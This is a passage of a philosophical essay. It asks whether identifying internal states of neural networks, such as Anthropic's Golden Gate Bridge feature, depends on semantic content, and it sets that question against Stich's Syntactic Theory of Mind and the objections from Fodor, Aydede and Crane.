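# Whether identifying internal states of a learned model presupposes semantic interpretation

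## What it means to identify a state inside a network

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, which training automatically adjusts until the program does its task well. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains networks by their inner workings, usually point to internal states, such as a pattern of activity that stands for a city or for a bug in a piece of code. They therefore have to decide which patterns count as units, and when two patterns are instances of the same unit. They might be able to decide this from causes, effects and formal structure alone, or they might first have to settle what the patterns are about, which philosophers call semantic interpretation. Philosophers of psychology argued over the same choice long before anyone looked inside a language model, after Stephen Stich proposed that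 a science of the mind could classify mental states without mentioning their meaning.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied the internal activity of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's language models. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network that learns to rewrite this activity as a sum of a few patterns drawn from a large stock. The largest stock held about 34 million patterns. The strongest activations of pattern 31,164,353 are essentially all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, and its weaker ones include references to similar bridges, related tourist attractions and other monuments. The pattern also responds to photographs of the bridge, although the team trained the autoencoder only on text. Anthropic reports that it responds to discussions of the bridge in Japanese, Chinese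 and Greek. When Anthropic artificially strengthened the pattern, the model's replies began to focus on the bridge.

If the pattern named "Golden Gate Bridge" is active when the model reads an English travel post and again when it reads a Japanese news item, the researchers would say that one state occurred twice. But the model's activity as a whole will have differed a great deal between the two readings, so they need a reason to treat this part of it as a single state and the two occurrences as the same. Weak activations make this harder. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that most of the time the pattern is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Researchers who group all positive activations together therefore get a kind of state that the name describes badly, while those who group only the strong ones get a kind that the name fits but must justify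 the cutoff.

### Weights, neurons, directions and circuits

A language model cuts a text into short pieces, roughly words or parts of words, and turns each piece into a list of numbers, its activation vector. The vector then passes through a series of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back in. Engineers call this running sum the residual stream. In the standard design, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in a long survey, the two parts of a layer add to the stream in turn:

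stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between positions in the text. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. Training fixes the weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each quantity influences the next. The weights stay the same for every text, while the activations change. According to *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, the weights describe the direct effect of one unit on another in every context.

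In these models, a neuron is one unit inside an MLP. It computes a weighted sum of the incoming vector's entries, adds a constant and passes the result through a fixed function. The simplest such function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output is a single number, called the neuron's activation.

A direction involves many numbers at once. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a toy example with three neurons. A researcher prompts the model about cats in various contexts, averages the activations and gets [0.8, 0, 0.35]. The line from zero to that point is a candidate "cat" direction. If a new text produces [0.4, 0.9, 0.175], the second neuron is very active but plays no part in the cat direction, and the other two values are exactly half the cat average. Measured along the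 direction (a projection), the new state therefore contains half as much "cat" as the average cat text. The bridge pattern is a direction of this kind in the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, but with far more than three numbers.

A circuit is a larger unit, which Barez and colleagues define as a part of the network's computational graph, the map of which quantities feed into which. Its nodes may be whole components or smaller units such as directions, and its edges are the flows of information between them. The usual example is a pair of attention heads (sub-units of an attention layer) that together let a model pick up a pattern from its input text.

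### An open causal graph without ready-made units

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers with a copy of a network can record every weight and activation, so the difficulty lies in the system's complexity. Researchers can also change any number and run the network again, which lets them establish cause and effect more thoroughly than any neuroscientist can in a brain. The remaining problem, as Anthropic described it in 2023, is that researchers know the exact mathematics of the trained network, in which each neuron does simple arithmetic, but do not know why those operations produce the network's behaviour.

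Part of the trouble is that the graph does not come with its units marked. The residual stream shows this most clearly. Suppose we multiply the stream's vector h by a rotation matrix R and change the weights W of every component that reads from the stream to WRᵀ. Each component then computes WRᵀRh, which equals Wh because RᵀR is the identity. If we make the matching change to the components that write to the stream, the network gives the same output as before for every input, apart from a normalisation step that analysts usually set aside. But the stream's coordinates now hold different numbers, and a causal graph in the old coordinates is as correct as one in the new coordinates. Barez and colleagues say that such a space has a non-privileged basis, meaning that nothing in the computation singles out one set of axes. The Golden Gate direction is in a space of this sort, so Templeton and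 colleagues could not have used the network's axes to decide where to look.

ReLU acts on each neuron in an MLP separately, so rotating the activations before ReLU and rotating them back afterwards can change the result. Applied to the pair (1, −1), ReLU gives (1, 0). If the pair is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The neurons therefore form a privileged basis and have a claim to be real divisions within the network.

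Even so, neurons may not be the right units for explaining what the network does, because many of them respond to things that seem unrelated. The most famous example, in an image-recognition model, fired for the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Cases like it persuaded much of the field to give up on neurons and look for directions in activation space. Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that this was a mistake and that most neurons do one intelligible job. On this account, the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. On other grounds, Arora, Wu and colleagues' *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found that neurons do as well as sparse autoencoder features on one measure,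 the number of units needed to explain a computation. Goodfire, the company where Cammarata works, has also argued that networks often represent concepts as curved shapes in several dimensions, which methods that look for straight lines will miss.

These proposals all concern networks whose every number is available, so it is not obvious that more measurement of the same kind would decide between them. One response is to doubt that a single correct answer exists. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) compares dividing a network to dividing a body in biology, where one scientist studies organs and another studies cells, and neither division is the only true one. The paper proposes judging a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. That may well be right, but a researcher who accepts it still needs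 a rule for identifying the units under a given division, and that rule may or may not mention what the units are about.

### Types, vehicles and roles

In philosophy, a state token is one particular state at one time, and a state type is a kind to which many tokens can belong. For example, the word "banana" contains three tokens of the letter type "a". (Language-model engineers also use "token" in an unrelated sense, for a piece of text.) A rule of individuation determines when two tokens belong to the same type. A bank sorts coins by denomination and a scrap dealer sorts the same coins by metal, and neither is mistaken. In the bridge case, "any positive activation of pattern 31,164,353" and "any activation above half its maximum" are two rules of individuation that sort the same episodes into different types.

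The content of a state is what it represents, and its vehicle is the internal item that carries the content. On a road sign, the painted metal is the vehicle and "school ahead" is the content. Williams and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers use "feature" for both, sometimes meaning a direction inside the model and sometimes the Golden Gate Bridge itself. The cat-and-car neuron shows why the difference matters. When Cammarata looked at it again, its weights and the images that made it fire were the same, and only the content that an observer assigned to it changed. Everyone could agree on the vehicle throughout, although the network's architecture already marks out a neuron as a unit, which it does not do for a direction in the residual stream.

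It helps to have a term that leaves open whether a state has content. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares how several sciences speak of representation, uses "internal state" this way, to mean something a scientist has measured that may or may not represent anything.

The functional role of a state is the pattern of causes and effects that it has or would have. The role of a thermostat's switch, for instance, is to close when the room cools and thereby start the heating. The role of the bridge direction includes which inputs raise it, which outputs it makes more likely, and what would happen if someone turned it up. A researcher can describe all this arithmetically by giving the vectors and weights involved. It is shorter and far more useful to say "it goes up on text about the bridge". A researcher who says this is already classifying the inputs by what they are about, but is not yet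 claiming that the state itself is about anything.

A state's causal role and its content may also be more closely related than the separate terms suggest. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that, at least in some cases, a vehicle's causal role captures its content, if that role is understood as the part played by a variable in a suitable abstract model of the computation. If so, a researcher who specifies the role also specifies the content, perhaps without noticing.

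### Three senses of "presuppose"

The claim that identifying a state presupposes interpreting it could mean any of three things, and the answer in the bridge case is different for each.

Constitutive dependence holds when content is part of what makes a state the type it is. One way to test for it is to keep the causal role fixed and vary the content. Suppose that in a second world the same sentences describe a different bridge with the same name, and a model there has learned exactly the same weights. Content is constitutive of the type if the two models are in different types of state when the direction is active, and not if they are in the same type. The answer depends on which type is meant. "Pattern 31,164,353 of this autoencoder" names a list of numbers, which can be defined without mentioning the bridge. It is harder to say whether the bridge is needed to define "the Golden Gate Bridge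 feature" as a kind that might also occur in another company's model. The numbers there will be different, so the two states must share something else, which could be a similar causal role or could be that both represent the bridge.

Identification depends on content in discovery when a researcher could define the type without content but needs content to find it. For example, three numbers define the three-neuron cat direction, but the researcher found it by collecting cases that had to do with cats. Templeton and colleagues, by contrast, found the bridge direction by training an autoencoder to rebuild the model's activity while using few patterns at once. This objective does not refer to bridges or any other subject. They learned what the direction responds to only afterwards, by reading the texts on which it was strongest.

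Dependence in selection arises when many units can be defined without reference to content, but researchers single one out because of its content. About 65 per cent of the 34 million patterns never became active in a sample of ten million pieces of text, which leaves roughly 12 million live ones. The bridge pattern is famous, unlike nearly all the others, because Templeton and colleagues, by their own account, chose showcase examples that had straightforward interpretations. A different rule would have led to different choices. For example, someone could rank the patterns by how much the model's predictions worsen when each one is removed, without asking what any of them is about.

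Identifying a state can therefore depend on its content in one sense but not in another. Taken as lists of numbers, the bridge and cat directions do not depend on content for their definition. The bridge direction depends on content only for its selection, while the cat direction depends on it for its discovery. A definition can also depend on content when discovery does not. An archaeologist can gather every occurrence of a sign in an undeciphered script by its shape, without knowing what it means. If the sign is a word for grain, the archaeologist has found tokens of the type "word for grain", which is defined by meaning, without interpreting them.

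The dispute over internal states is mainly about the constitutive sense, though evidence about the other two senses often comes up. Those who follow Stich think causal and formal role are enough to determine which internal states a system has and when two of them are the same, and that describing states by their content is optional. Their opponents think causal and formal facts leave too many ways of dividing the system up, and that we need some view of what its states are about to determine which differences between them count.

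## Stich's case for classifying mental states without their content

Stephen Stich, an American philosopher of mind, argued in 1978 that psychological laws should not refer to ordinary beliefs, and in 1983 he described a psychology that would do without them. His case concerns constitutive dependence, or whether being a particular mental state depends on having a particular content. It leaves open how a psychologist might first discover a state or why she would choose to study it.

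Most philosophers and psychologists at the time expected a scientific psychology to consist partly of laws about beliefs and desires. Stich (1978), in *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis*, gave the example of Jones, who is watching television with a lottery ticket in his hand and suddenly rushes to the phone. The natural explanation is that Jones believes he has won and must contact the lottery commission to collect, and that he wants the money. Those who hope for such a science take this explanation to be true and to be an instance of a law that mentions the property of believing that he has won.

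### The autonomy argument

Stich's first premise, the principle of psychological autonomy, restricts the properties that an explanatory psychology may use. According to the principle, a person and a molecule-for-molecule replica of that person would share all of these properties. In other words, these properties supervene on an organism's current, internal physical properties, which means that two organisms cannot differ in the properties psychology uses unless they also differ in those physical properties. Two organisms that differ only in their history or surroundings would therefore be the same for the purposes of such a psychology.

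This leaves out much that people would call psychological. A replica that came into being this morning cannot remember watching the Watergate hearings, however vividly it seems to. Stich treats remembering, knowing and seeing as hybrids of a state in the head and some fact about the world or the past, and he thinks the fact does not help explain behaviour. If Jones writes in an exam that there is no greatest prime number, he does so because he believes it. He would write the same thing whether he knew it or had picked it up from someone who was guessing.

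The second premise is that two belief tokens differ in type if one is true and the other is false. Stich then needed replicas whose beliefs differ in truth value, and he offered four kinds of case. In the simplest, Stich correctly believes that he has tasted a particular wine, a Château d'Yquem 1962. His newly built replica has the corresponding belief about itself, which is false because it has never tasted anything. In another case, Stich has himself frozen, and someone ships him to Iceland and thaws him a century or two later, atom for atom as he was. He still believes that it is the twentieth century and that there are strawberry farms nearby. Both beliefs were true when he was frozen and are now false.

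A language model can be in a situation much like the thawed traveller's. If someone asks the same model in two different years who a country's president is, with random sampling turned off, the model has the same activations both times, but its answer may be true the first year and false the second. Under the autonomy principle, the two episodes are of the same type.

The other two cases use Twin Earth, a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Twin Earth is a distant planet almost exactly like ours, where each of us has a double. The liquid that fills its lakes, and that its inhabitants call "water", is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. In 1700 an ancestor of Stich's hears from a source he trusts that lizards dissolve in water, and believes it. His double on Twin Earth hears the same words and also believes them. No lizards dissolve in H₂O, but in the story some dissolve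 in XYZ, so the ancestor's belief is false and the double's is true. By the second premise, their beliefs are of different types. By the first premise, differences between doubles cannot matter to explanatory psychology, so the property of believing that lizards dissolve in water has no place in it. The previous section's two models with identical weights and different bridges are a case of the same kind.

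Stich argued that this excludes a large class of beliefs from any laws of belief, including most beliefs about oneself, one's place and time, particular people and kinds of stuff. He did not claim that it rules out such laws altogether. But everyday explanations like the one about Jones were the main reason to expect a belief-desire science, and many of them turn out not to be instances of laws about the beliefs they mention.

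### Objections to the two premises

Stich offered little support for the autonomy principle because he thought it was obvious. He reported in 1978 that he had yet to meet a psychologist who disagreed. In *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, an essay from 1991, Stich (2011) names Tyler Burge, Patricia Kitcher, Joseph Owens and Lynne Rudder Baker among the philosophers who did disagree. They held that explanatory psychology does not, and should not, restrict itself to properties that doubles share.

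Whether doubles behave alike depends on how one describes the behaviour that psychology is supposed to explain. If the behaviour is moving an arm, they behave alike and their surroundings are irrelevant. If it is drinking water, they do not, since one of them drinks XYZ. Many respectable classifications depend on relations in this way. Sunburn, for example, has to come from the sun, so identical skin damage from a lamp would not be sunburn. Stich's exam example shows that some relational facts are irrelevant to some explanations, but not that they are irrelevant to all of them. An explanation of why a population reliably finds water, for instance, would have to mention water.

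The second premise has had two kinds of critic. Some deny that doubles' beliefs differ in truth conditions. Others, more damagingly, say that people do not consistently treat a difference in truth conditions as a difference in belief. Stich had already responded to the second objection in an appendix to *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis*. If Smith and Jones each believe that he himself will win the next presidential election, it is equally natural to say that they have the same belief and that they have different ones. Stich conceded that ordinary intuitions "will not bear the weight" of his premise. He fell back on a narrower claim, that autonomy conflicts with any view on which believing is a relation to an abstract object, such as a proposition, that represents the world as being a certain way. This claim still applies to many theories of content.

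Claire Hewson, at the University of Edinburgh's Centre for Cognitive Science, later tested the ordinary concept of belief in experiments and found that people's attributions favour a narrow account, on which doubles believe the same thing. Stich had tried his examples only informally, on acquaintances and students, and one of them, a well-known psychologist, had the opposite intuitions to everyone else. Hewson's experiments therefore carry some weight, and if her findings are right, ordinary beliefs may comply with the autonomy principle after all. But they do not affect the case against content that Stich went on to make in 1983, most of which is unrelated to Twin Earth.

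### The Syntactic Theory of Mind

Stich's book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983) starts from the idea, popular at the time, that having a belief means having a sentence stored in the brain. This idea requires a rule for when two people have the same sentence in their heads. In the chapter *Beliefs as Mental Sentences*, Stich imagines that everyone has a tiny screen in the skull that displays their beliefs in English. Otto's screen shows "It's raining" whenever snow begins to fall. He opens his umbrella only when the screen shows "It's snowing", and he expresses the belief behind "It's raining" by saying "Es schneit". Otto's "It's raining" is clearly the belief that it is snowing, so the shape of an inscription does not determine its type. Allowing each person a private code that maps sentences to inscriptions does not help either. As Stich puts it, "functions are cheap",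 so some code will map any given inscription to any given sentence.

That leaves two serious ways of typing the inscriptions. One groups them by content, and the other by their potential causal links with stimuli, other mental states and behaviour. Stich calls the second a narrow causal account. Jerry Fodor, the leading defender of the idea of sentences in the head, thought that the two groupings would coincide almost exactly. Stich thought that they would differ, that ordinary talk of belief groups states by content, and that science should group them by their causal links.

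Stich called the result the Syntactic Theory of Mind, a name that can mislead because syntactic properties are easily confused with formal ones. Devitt (1991), in *Why Fodor Can't Have It Both Ways*, separates a symbol's formal properties, such as its shape or the pattern of switches that stores it, from its syntactic properties, which it has because of its relations to other symbols. Two printed copies of "Dad is cooking" can look identical but differ in syntax, depending on whether Dad is doing the cooking or being cooked. Stich's syntax is relational in this way, so no one could tell the syntactic type of a piece of brain tissue by examining it in isolation.

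A theory of the kind Stich proposed has three parts. First, the psychologist specifies a class of abstract objects with a formal structure, such as the formulas P, Q and "if P then Q". She needs rules for building these formulas but does not need to say what they mean.

Second, she hypothesises that every person the theory covers has a set of internal state types that help to produce behaviour, and that some mapping pairs those types with the formulas. Stich claims only that each person has such a mapping. It may differ between people, so quite different neural states in two people may be paired with the same formula. This would give one answer to the earlier puzzle of what a "Golden Gate Bridge" state in one company's model could share with a state in another's, where the numbers are all different. The two states would share a formula, because a single theory would be true of both models.

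Third, the psychologist uses the formulas to state causal generalisations. Some link stimuli to states, others link states to one another, and others link states to behaviour. A typical one is that anybody with belief-like states mapped to P and to "if P then Q" tends to acquire a belief-like state mapped to Q. This part also addresses the problem that functions from states to formulas are easy to construct, because a mapping is acceptable only if the causal relations among the states mirror the formal relations among the formulas.

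Aydede (1998), in *Syntax, Content, and Functionalism*, who thinks that the theory fails and that psychology cannot avoid content, sets out its logic more explicitly than Stich did. Write B(P) for a belief-like state mapped to P, and D(R) for a desire-like state mapped to R. A theory in miniature might contain just three generalisations:

1. Stimulus s causes B(P).
2. B(P) and B(if P then Q) together cause B(Q).
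3. B(Q) and D(R) together cause movement m.

Joined together, they make one long sentence, T[s, B(P), B(if P then Q), B(Q), D(R), m]. We can identify the stimulus and the movement independently of the theory, but not B and D. So we take those two out, put variables in their places, and say that something fills them:

there are functions f and g such that T[s, f(P), f(if P then Q), f(Q), g(R), m]

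Logicians call this a Ramsey sentence. If exactly one pair of functions makes it true, B is by definition the first member of that pair and D is the second. In a given person, B(P) is then whatever state is caused by s and combines with the state in the "if P then Q" position to cause the state in the Q position, and so on as far as m. Nothing else about the state matters to its type. One can think of s as drops of water on the skin and m as the arm movements that open an umbrella, but the definition doesn't use this interpretation. The letter P only marks a position, and replacing it throughout with any unused letter would not change which states the theory picks out.

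It follows that the whole theory fixes a state's syntactic type, so adding a fourth generalisation could change what it takes to be in B(P). Real people will not fit every generalisation perfectly, so Stich required a state to satisfy only a substantial number of them and admitted that this makes the types somewhat vague.

### Fat and skinny syntax

Devitt noticed that Stich had not settled when states in two different people are tokens of the same syntactic type. On a lenient standard, they need only interact with other internal states in the same pattern. A stricter standard also requires their links with stimuli and behaviour to match. In *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, Stich named these the skinny and the fat standard, and said that he had always meant the fat one.

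The choice suits a theory whose purpose is to explain behaviour. In the miniature theory, skinny syntax would keep the second generalisation and discard the other two. Suppose that a state mapped to U responds to snow as the state mapped to P responds to rain, and that it combines with "if U then V" to produce V. The second generalisation would still hold if we swapped the two states. Their links with stimuli distinguish them, whereas the further internal links in a larger theory might not.

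Fat syntax also satisfies the autonomy principle. The relevant stimuli and movements are events at the surface of the body, and two replicas are disposed to respond to the same stimuli with the same movements. Fat syntax meets this requirement only if the psychologist describes the stimuli without using content. For the bridge direction in Claude 3 Sonnet, that would mean listing the inputs as strings of characters rather than as "texts about the bridge". Stich doubted that his theory would comfortably fit any kind of neural network, and he said that he had in mind the psychology of the 1970s and early 1980s, before such models became popular.

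### Why content makes a poor scientific classification

The best-known case against content is that of Mrs T, a woman whom Stich's family employed when he was a child. Stich describes her in the chapter *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*. As a young woman she followed politics closely, and the assassination of President McKinley in 1901 shocked her. In her sixties she still liked to recount it. In her seventies her memory failed until she could not say who George Washington was or what a president did, although her reasoning seemed as sharp as ever. Some weeks before she died, if someone asked her what had happened to McKinley, she would answer that he had been assassinated. But she could not say whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination was, or what dying was.

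Almost everybody Stich asked said that Mrs. T did not believe McKinley was assassinated. If we assume, as a simplification, that the disease only erased most of her stored beliefs, then the state behind her answer kept all of its causal potential. It would interact with her other beliefs just as before if they came back. On a narrow causal account, which counts potential as well as actual interactions, she was still in the same type of state as before her illness.

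In a passage Aydede quotes, Stich also imagines telling Mrs T that if McKinley was assassinated, then he is buried in Ohio. She replies that he is buried in Ohio. The second generalisation of the miniature theory covers her inference. A psychologist who can state laws only in terms of content must either leave her out of those laws or explain the inference by a belief that, by ordinary standards, she no longer has.

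In other cases people overlook very large causal differences. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing in early childhood. If a trustworthy person had told her and a sighted and hearing person that there was a cat in the next room, we would ordinarily say that both came to believe the same thing. Yet many sights and sounds could produce that belief in the other listener but never in Keller, so their states differ greatly in fat syntax. Classifying states by content therefore separates Mrs T's late state from her earlier one, though their causal potential is the same, and groups Keller's state with the other listener's, though their causal potential is very different.

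Stich explains the pattern with an account of what people are doing when they ascribe beliefs, which he begins to set out in the chapter *A Content Theory of Belief*. When I say "Otto believes that it is snowing", I am comparing Otto with myself. Roughly, I am saying that he is in a state like the one that would normally lie behind my own sincere utterance of "It is snowing". The relevant likeness has three dimensions:

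| Dimension | What makes two beliefs alike | A case that turns on it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal pattern | Similar potential links with stimuli, other states and behaviour | Helen Keller and the cat |
| Ideology | Similar networks of surrounding beliefs | Mrs T and McKinley |
| Reference | Being about the same things | Tom, Dick and "Ike" |

Tom and Dick illustrate the last of these. Tom is a young man of our own time who knows half a dozen facts about Eisenhower, a politician called Ike. Dick lives in Victorian England and knows the same facts about a different politician, Reginald Angell-James, also called Ike. Each says that Ike was a politician who played a lot of golf. Their mental states have the same causal potential and are surrounded by matching beliefs, but most people say that Tom and Dick believe different things.

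The weight of each dimension depends on the conversation. People who would happily say that a blind man and a sighted man share a belief become uneasy about saying so when the blindness is at issue. When Stich's eight-year-old son said that E = mc², Stich was strongly inclined to say that the boy did not believe what a physicist believes. In other examples, most people feel that the answer to whether two people share a belief is both yes and no.

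That instability is Stich's main reason for keeping content out of science. Whether a state counts as the belief that p can change with the setting in which someone asks, even though the state itself stays the same. Speakers also ascribe beliefs by comparing others with themselves, so small children, people with brain damage, members of distant cultures and animals become harder to describe the less they resemble the speaker, even if their inner states follow causal laws. The Syntactic Theory keeps the causal dimension and drops the other two.

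This argument rests on judgments about examples, and Stich said he would be very uncomfortable relying on them alone. He thought awkward examples seldom defeat a theory until a better theory explains them. His account of ascription explains the examples rather well, but it is an account of the everyday word "belief". Scientists have often adopted an everyday word and made its meaning more precise, as physicists did with "force", and a critic may ask why psychologists could not do the same with content.

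### Fodor's two replies

Fodor accepted both premises of the autonomy argument and looked for a more technical kind of content that doubles would share. Stich had foreseen this move in *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis* and thought it unpromising. What the two lizard-believers share determines neither truth value nor reference, so he saw no reason to call it a belief.

In *Psychosemantics* (1987) Fodor defined narrow content as a function from contexts to ordinary, or broad, contents. For the thought that a person on Earth expresses with "Water is wet", the narrow content is a rule that gives the broad content "H₂O is wet" if the thinker lives on Earth and "XYZ is wet" if the thinker lives on Twin Earth. Doubles share this rule, since each would think what the other thinks if it lived in the other's surroundings.

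Many people complained that nobody could say what a narrow content is. "Water is wet" will not do, because the double does not think that. Stich defended Fodor on this point in *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*. He proposed that someone believes [p], in brackets, if that person believes p or is the double of someone who does. The brackets produce some odd results. In a country where southerners make their pots of aluminium and northerners make them of molybdenum, which they call "aluminium", a southerner and his northern double will each believe both [pots are made of aluminium] and [pots are made of molybdenum]. Stich considers this harmless, and the bracketed terms as clear as the ordinary ones they come from.

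Stich's main objection to narrow content is that it is too coarse. Fodor agreed with him that the mind is a "syntax-driven machine", whose processes respond only to the syntactic properties of its states. If so, the laws that describe those processes should be as fine-grained as the syntax. Keller's belief about the cat and Stich's own have the same broad content, and therefore the same narrow content, but they differ in fat syntax. Good and bad reasoners often share a belief by ordinary standards, but the belief interacts differently with the rest of what they think, so it differs even in skinny syntax. Laws about narrow content would treat all these cases alike, and would inherit the vagueness of the broad content from which Fodor constructs it.

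The philosopher Kenneth Taylor suggested that if narrow content is strictly a function, Keller's thought and Stich's may differ in it after all, because their broad contents could diverge in some context. Stich replied that the same would then hold of people who differ from him much less than Keller does, so only exact doubles would share narrow content. This is a good reply, but fat syntax has a similar problem. Hardly any two people have exactly the same causal links, so Stich asks only for "basically the same pattern", and someone has to judge how close is close enough. Aydede argues more generally that the faults Stich finds in content recur in his own theory. Fodor abandoned narrow content in 1994, having decided that psychology could manage without it.

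Fodor's other reply, which does not depend on narrow content, is that Stich confused a law with the mechanism that implements it. It is more or less a law that tall parents have tall children, but the genetic mechanism behind it can be described without mentioning height. In the same way, psychological laws could be stated in terms of content while the mechanisms that implement them respond only to syntax. Devitt thinks such appeals to levels are too easy, since anyone could rescue any discredited idea by assigning it to its own level. He requires that the higher-level description explain something the lower-level theory does not, and that the properties it mentions depend on the lower-level ones in some intelligible way. He argues that Fodor's version fails both conditions, although he too wants psychology to keep content.

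The first condition is the important one for Stich. Height is a much coarser category than genes, yet the law about tall parents still holds. So the coarseness of content is a fault only if content allows no generalisations worth stating, and it may well allow some. If Helen Keller and a hearing person both dislike cats, and each learns that there is one in the next room, both will probably ask somebody to remove it. That is a rough generalisation about two people whose states differ enormously in fat syntax, and it is hard to see how to state it without mentioning that both beliefs are about a cat. Stich's examples show that a psychology limited to content would miss many truths about how minds work, but they leave open whether a psychology limited to syntax would miss some too.

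### Whether beliefs exist

Stich's official thesis was that a serious scientific psychology should not use everyday intentional notions such as belief and desire. He points out in *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax* that this is compatible with there being no beliefs, and with everyday psychology being far from the truth, but entails neither. Beliefs could exist even if scientific psychology had no use for the notion, just as weeds exist although botanists have no use for the category "weed".

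Readers nevertheless often took him to be denying that beliefs exist, and his book encouraged this reading. In *A Content Theory of Belief* he wrote that it was "up for grabs" whether the terms of everyday psychology denote anything. Stich and Ravenscroft later divided eliminativism into four claims: "belief" and "desire" are terms in a commonsense theory of the mind, this theory is seriously mistaken, a mature science will not refer to beliefs and desires, and beliefs and desires do not exist. A person can accept the first three claims and reject the last.

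By the time of *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996), Stich had given up his argument that beliefs do not exist. Inferring this from the claim that the everyday theory of belief is badly wrong requires an assumption about how words refer to things, and he no longer thought that any theory of reference could settle the matter. Ancient astronomers were wrong about nearly everything to do with the stars, yet nobody concludes that the stars they talked about did not exist. Stich's change of mind concerned whether beliefs exist, so a psychologist could accept it and still sort inner states by their causal roles, as he had earlier proposed.

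## Arguments that syntactic classification relies on content

Stich's theory sorts mental states by their causal roles and describes those roles with uninterpreted formulas. Critics in the late 1980s and the 1990s argued that no psychologist could do this, or do it well, without content. Some held that content is part of what makes a syntactic type the type it is. Others gave arguments that support a weaker claim, either that a psychologist could not find the types without content or that she would have no reason to pick them out.

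### Whether causal roles are steadier than contents

Stich rejected content partly because it is vague and partly because it is holistic, meaning that whether a person has a given belief depends on many of her other beliefs. Aydede argues that syntactic types have both faults to the same degree:

1. The causal generalisations that cover a state determine its syntactic type.
2. General rules of inference cannot tell one formula from another, so the theory also needs generalisations about particular formulas.
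3. Generalisations about particular formulas hold only among people with similar beliefs.
4. So a state's syntactic type depends on the beliefs around it, just as its content does.

Stich accepts the first premise. The argument for the second is that a rule such as "P and 'if P then Q' together cause Q" applies to every formula alike and, given a suitable conditional, leads from any state to any other. A theory made only of such rules could not distinguish beliefs about cows from beliefs about bachelors. To do so, it needs specific links, such as one from "x is a bachelor" to "x is unmarried", where the English words stand in for uninterpreted formulas. Lawful links with stimuli and bodily movements might also help, but Aydede doubts that most beliefs have any. No particular stimulus typically causes the belief that Mozart was a freemason, as Stich himself had said when criticising theories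 that derive content from functional role.

The third premise is the controversial one. Aydede thinks the specific links in a definition should be lawful, together single out one state, and hold for many people. The link from "bachelor" to "unmarried" is lawful and widely shared, but there are too few links like it to single out most states. Aydede quotes the philosopher Ned Block's observation that cats are grown-up kittens and dogs are grown-up puppies, so the two patterns of links are identical once we remove the words. Adding looser links, such as one from "tiger" to "dangerous", makes the patterns more distinctive. But a person can think about tigers without thinking them dangerous, and the ancient Greeks apparently thought about stars without taking them to be celestial objects. A theorist who keeps adding links until every state has its own role will include links that hold for only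 one person, and then no two people will have states of the same type.

Aydede applies this to Mrs T, who could still say that McKinley had been assassinated after she had forgotten what an assassination was. Stich held that her state kept its causal potential. But one of the specific links should run from "someone was assassinated" to "someone is dead", and that link no longer worked in her. If the link had depended on a stored belief about assassinations, the type of her state depended on her other beliefs, which is the holism Stich complained of. If it was a separate rule of inference, she had lost the rule. One specific link did survive, since she still answered correctly when asked what had happened to McKinley, and fat syntax counts links between questions heard and sentences spoken. However, Stich required a state to satisfy a substantial number of generalisations, not just one.

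The same requirement could put two different states into one type. Aydede's example is a pair of states we would ordinarily call thoughts about gay people and thoughts about lesbians. Their causal roles probably differ in only a few links, such as one from "gay" to "male homosexual" and one from "lesbian" to "female homosexual". Anyone's "lesbian" state will therefore satisfy nearly all the generalisations for the "gay" state. Stich could call these links essential, but he would need a reason, and the obvious one is that they give the meanings of the words.

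He has a better reply. His theory maps all of a person's states to formulas together, so a psychologist can compare whole mappings and keep the one that makes the most generalisations true. A mapping that swaps the two states gets a few links wrong that the other mapping gets right, so the psychologist can reject it without saying which links are essential. This works as long as some difference favours one mapping over the other. There is one in Block's example because cats and dogs look and sound different, and the comparison needs only tendencies to respond to sights and sounds, not laws.

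The reply does not remove the vagueness, because two people's best mappings will still match only to some degree. Aydede is therefore right that Stich cannot reject content merely because it is a matter of degree. But two ways of classifying things can share a fault without either depending on the other, so the parity argument alone does not establish any of the three kinds of dependence.

Aydede then argues by elimination for constitutive dependence. States in different heads might be of the same type because of their physical properties, their functional roles or their contents. Almost nobody accepts the physical option, and he thinks he has refuted the functional one, so he concludes that content determines their type. In a footnote he admits that the question of what makes them the same type might have no answer, but he sets this possibility aside because cognitive psychology is successful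 and full of talk about content. He also admits that every existing account of content has problems. His argument rules out accounts on which content is a kind of functional role, so it depends on a theory of content that nobody has yet supplied.

### Whether structure without meaning is syntax

Crane (1990), in *The Language of Thought*, argues for constitutive dependence, claiming that if there are sentences in the head, they cannot have syntax without also having meaning. An inscription in the brain has many intrinsic properties, including chemical ones, and only some of them are syntactic, so a theorist must say which. Suppose that Alf wants to avoid poison, believes that eggs are poisonous and that this is an egg, and that these states together cause him to leave the egg alone. On Crane's reading, Fodor can say that the syntactic properties of Alf's inner sentences are the ones that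 enable them to cause inferences and intentional actions like this. Stich cannot give that answer because it mentions content.

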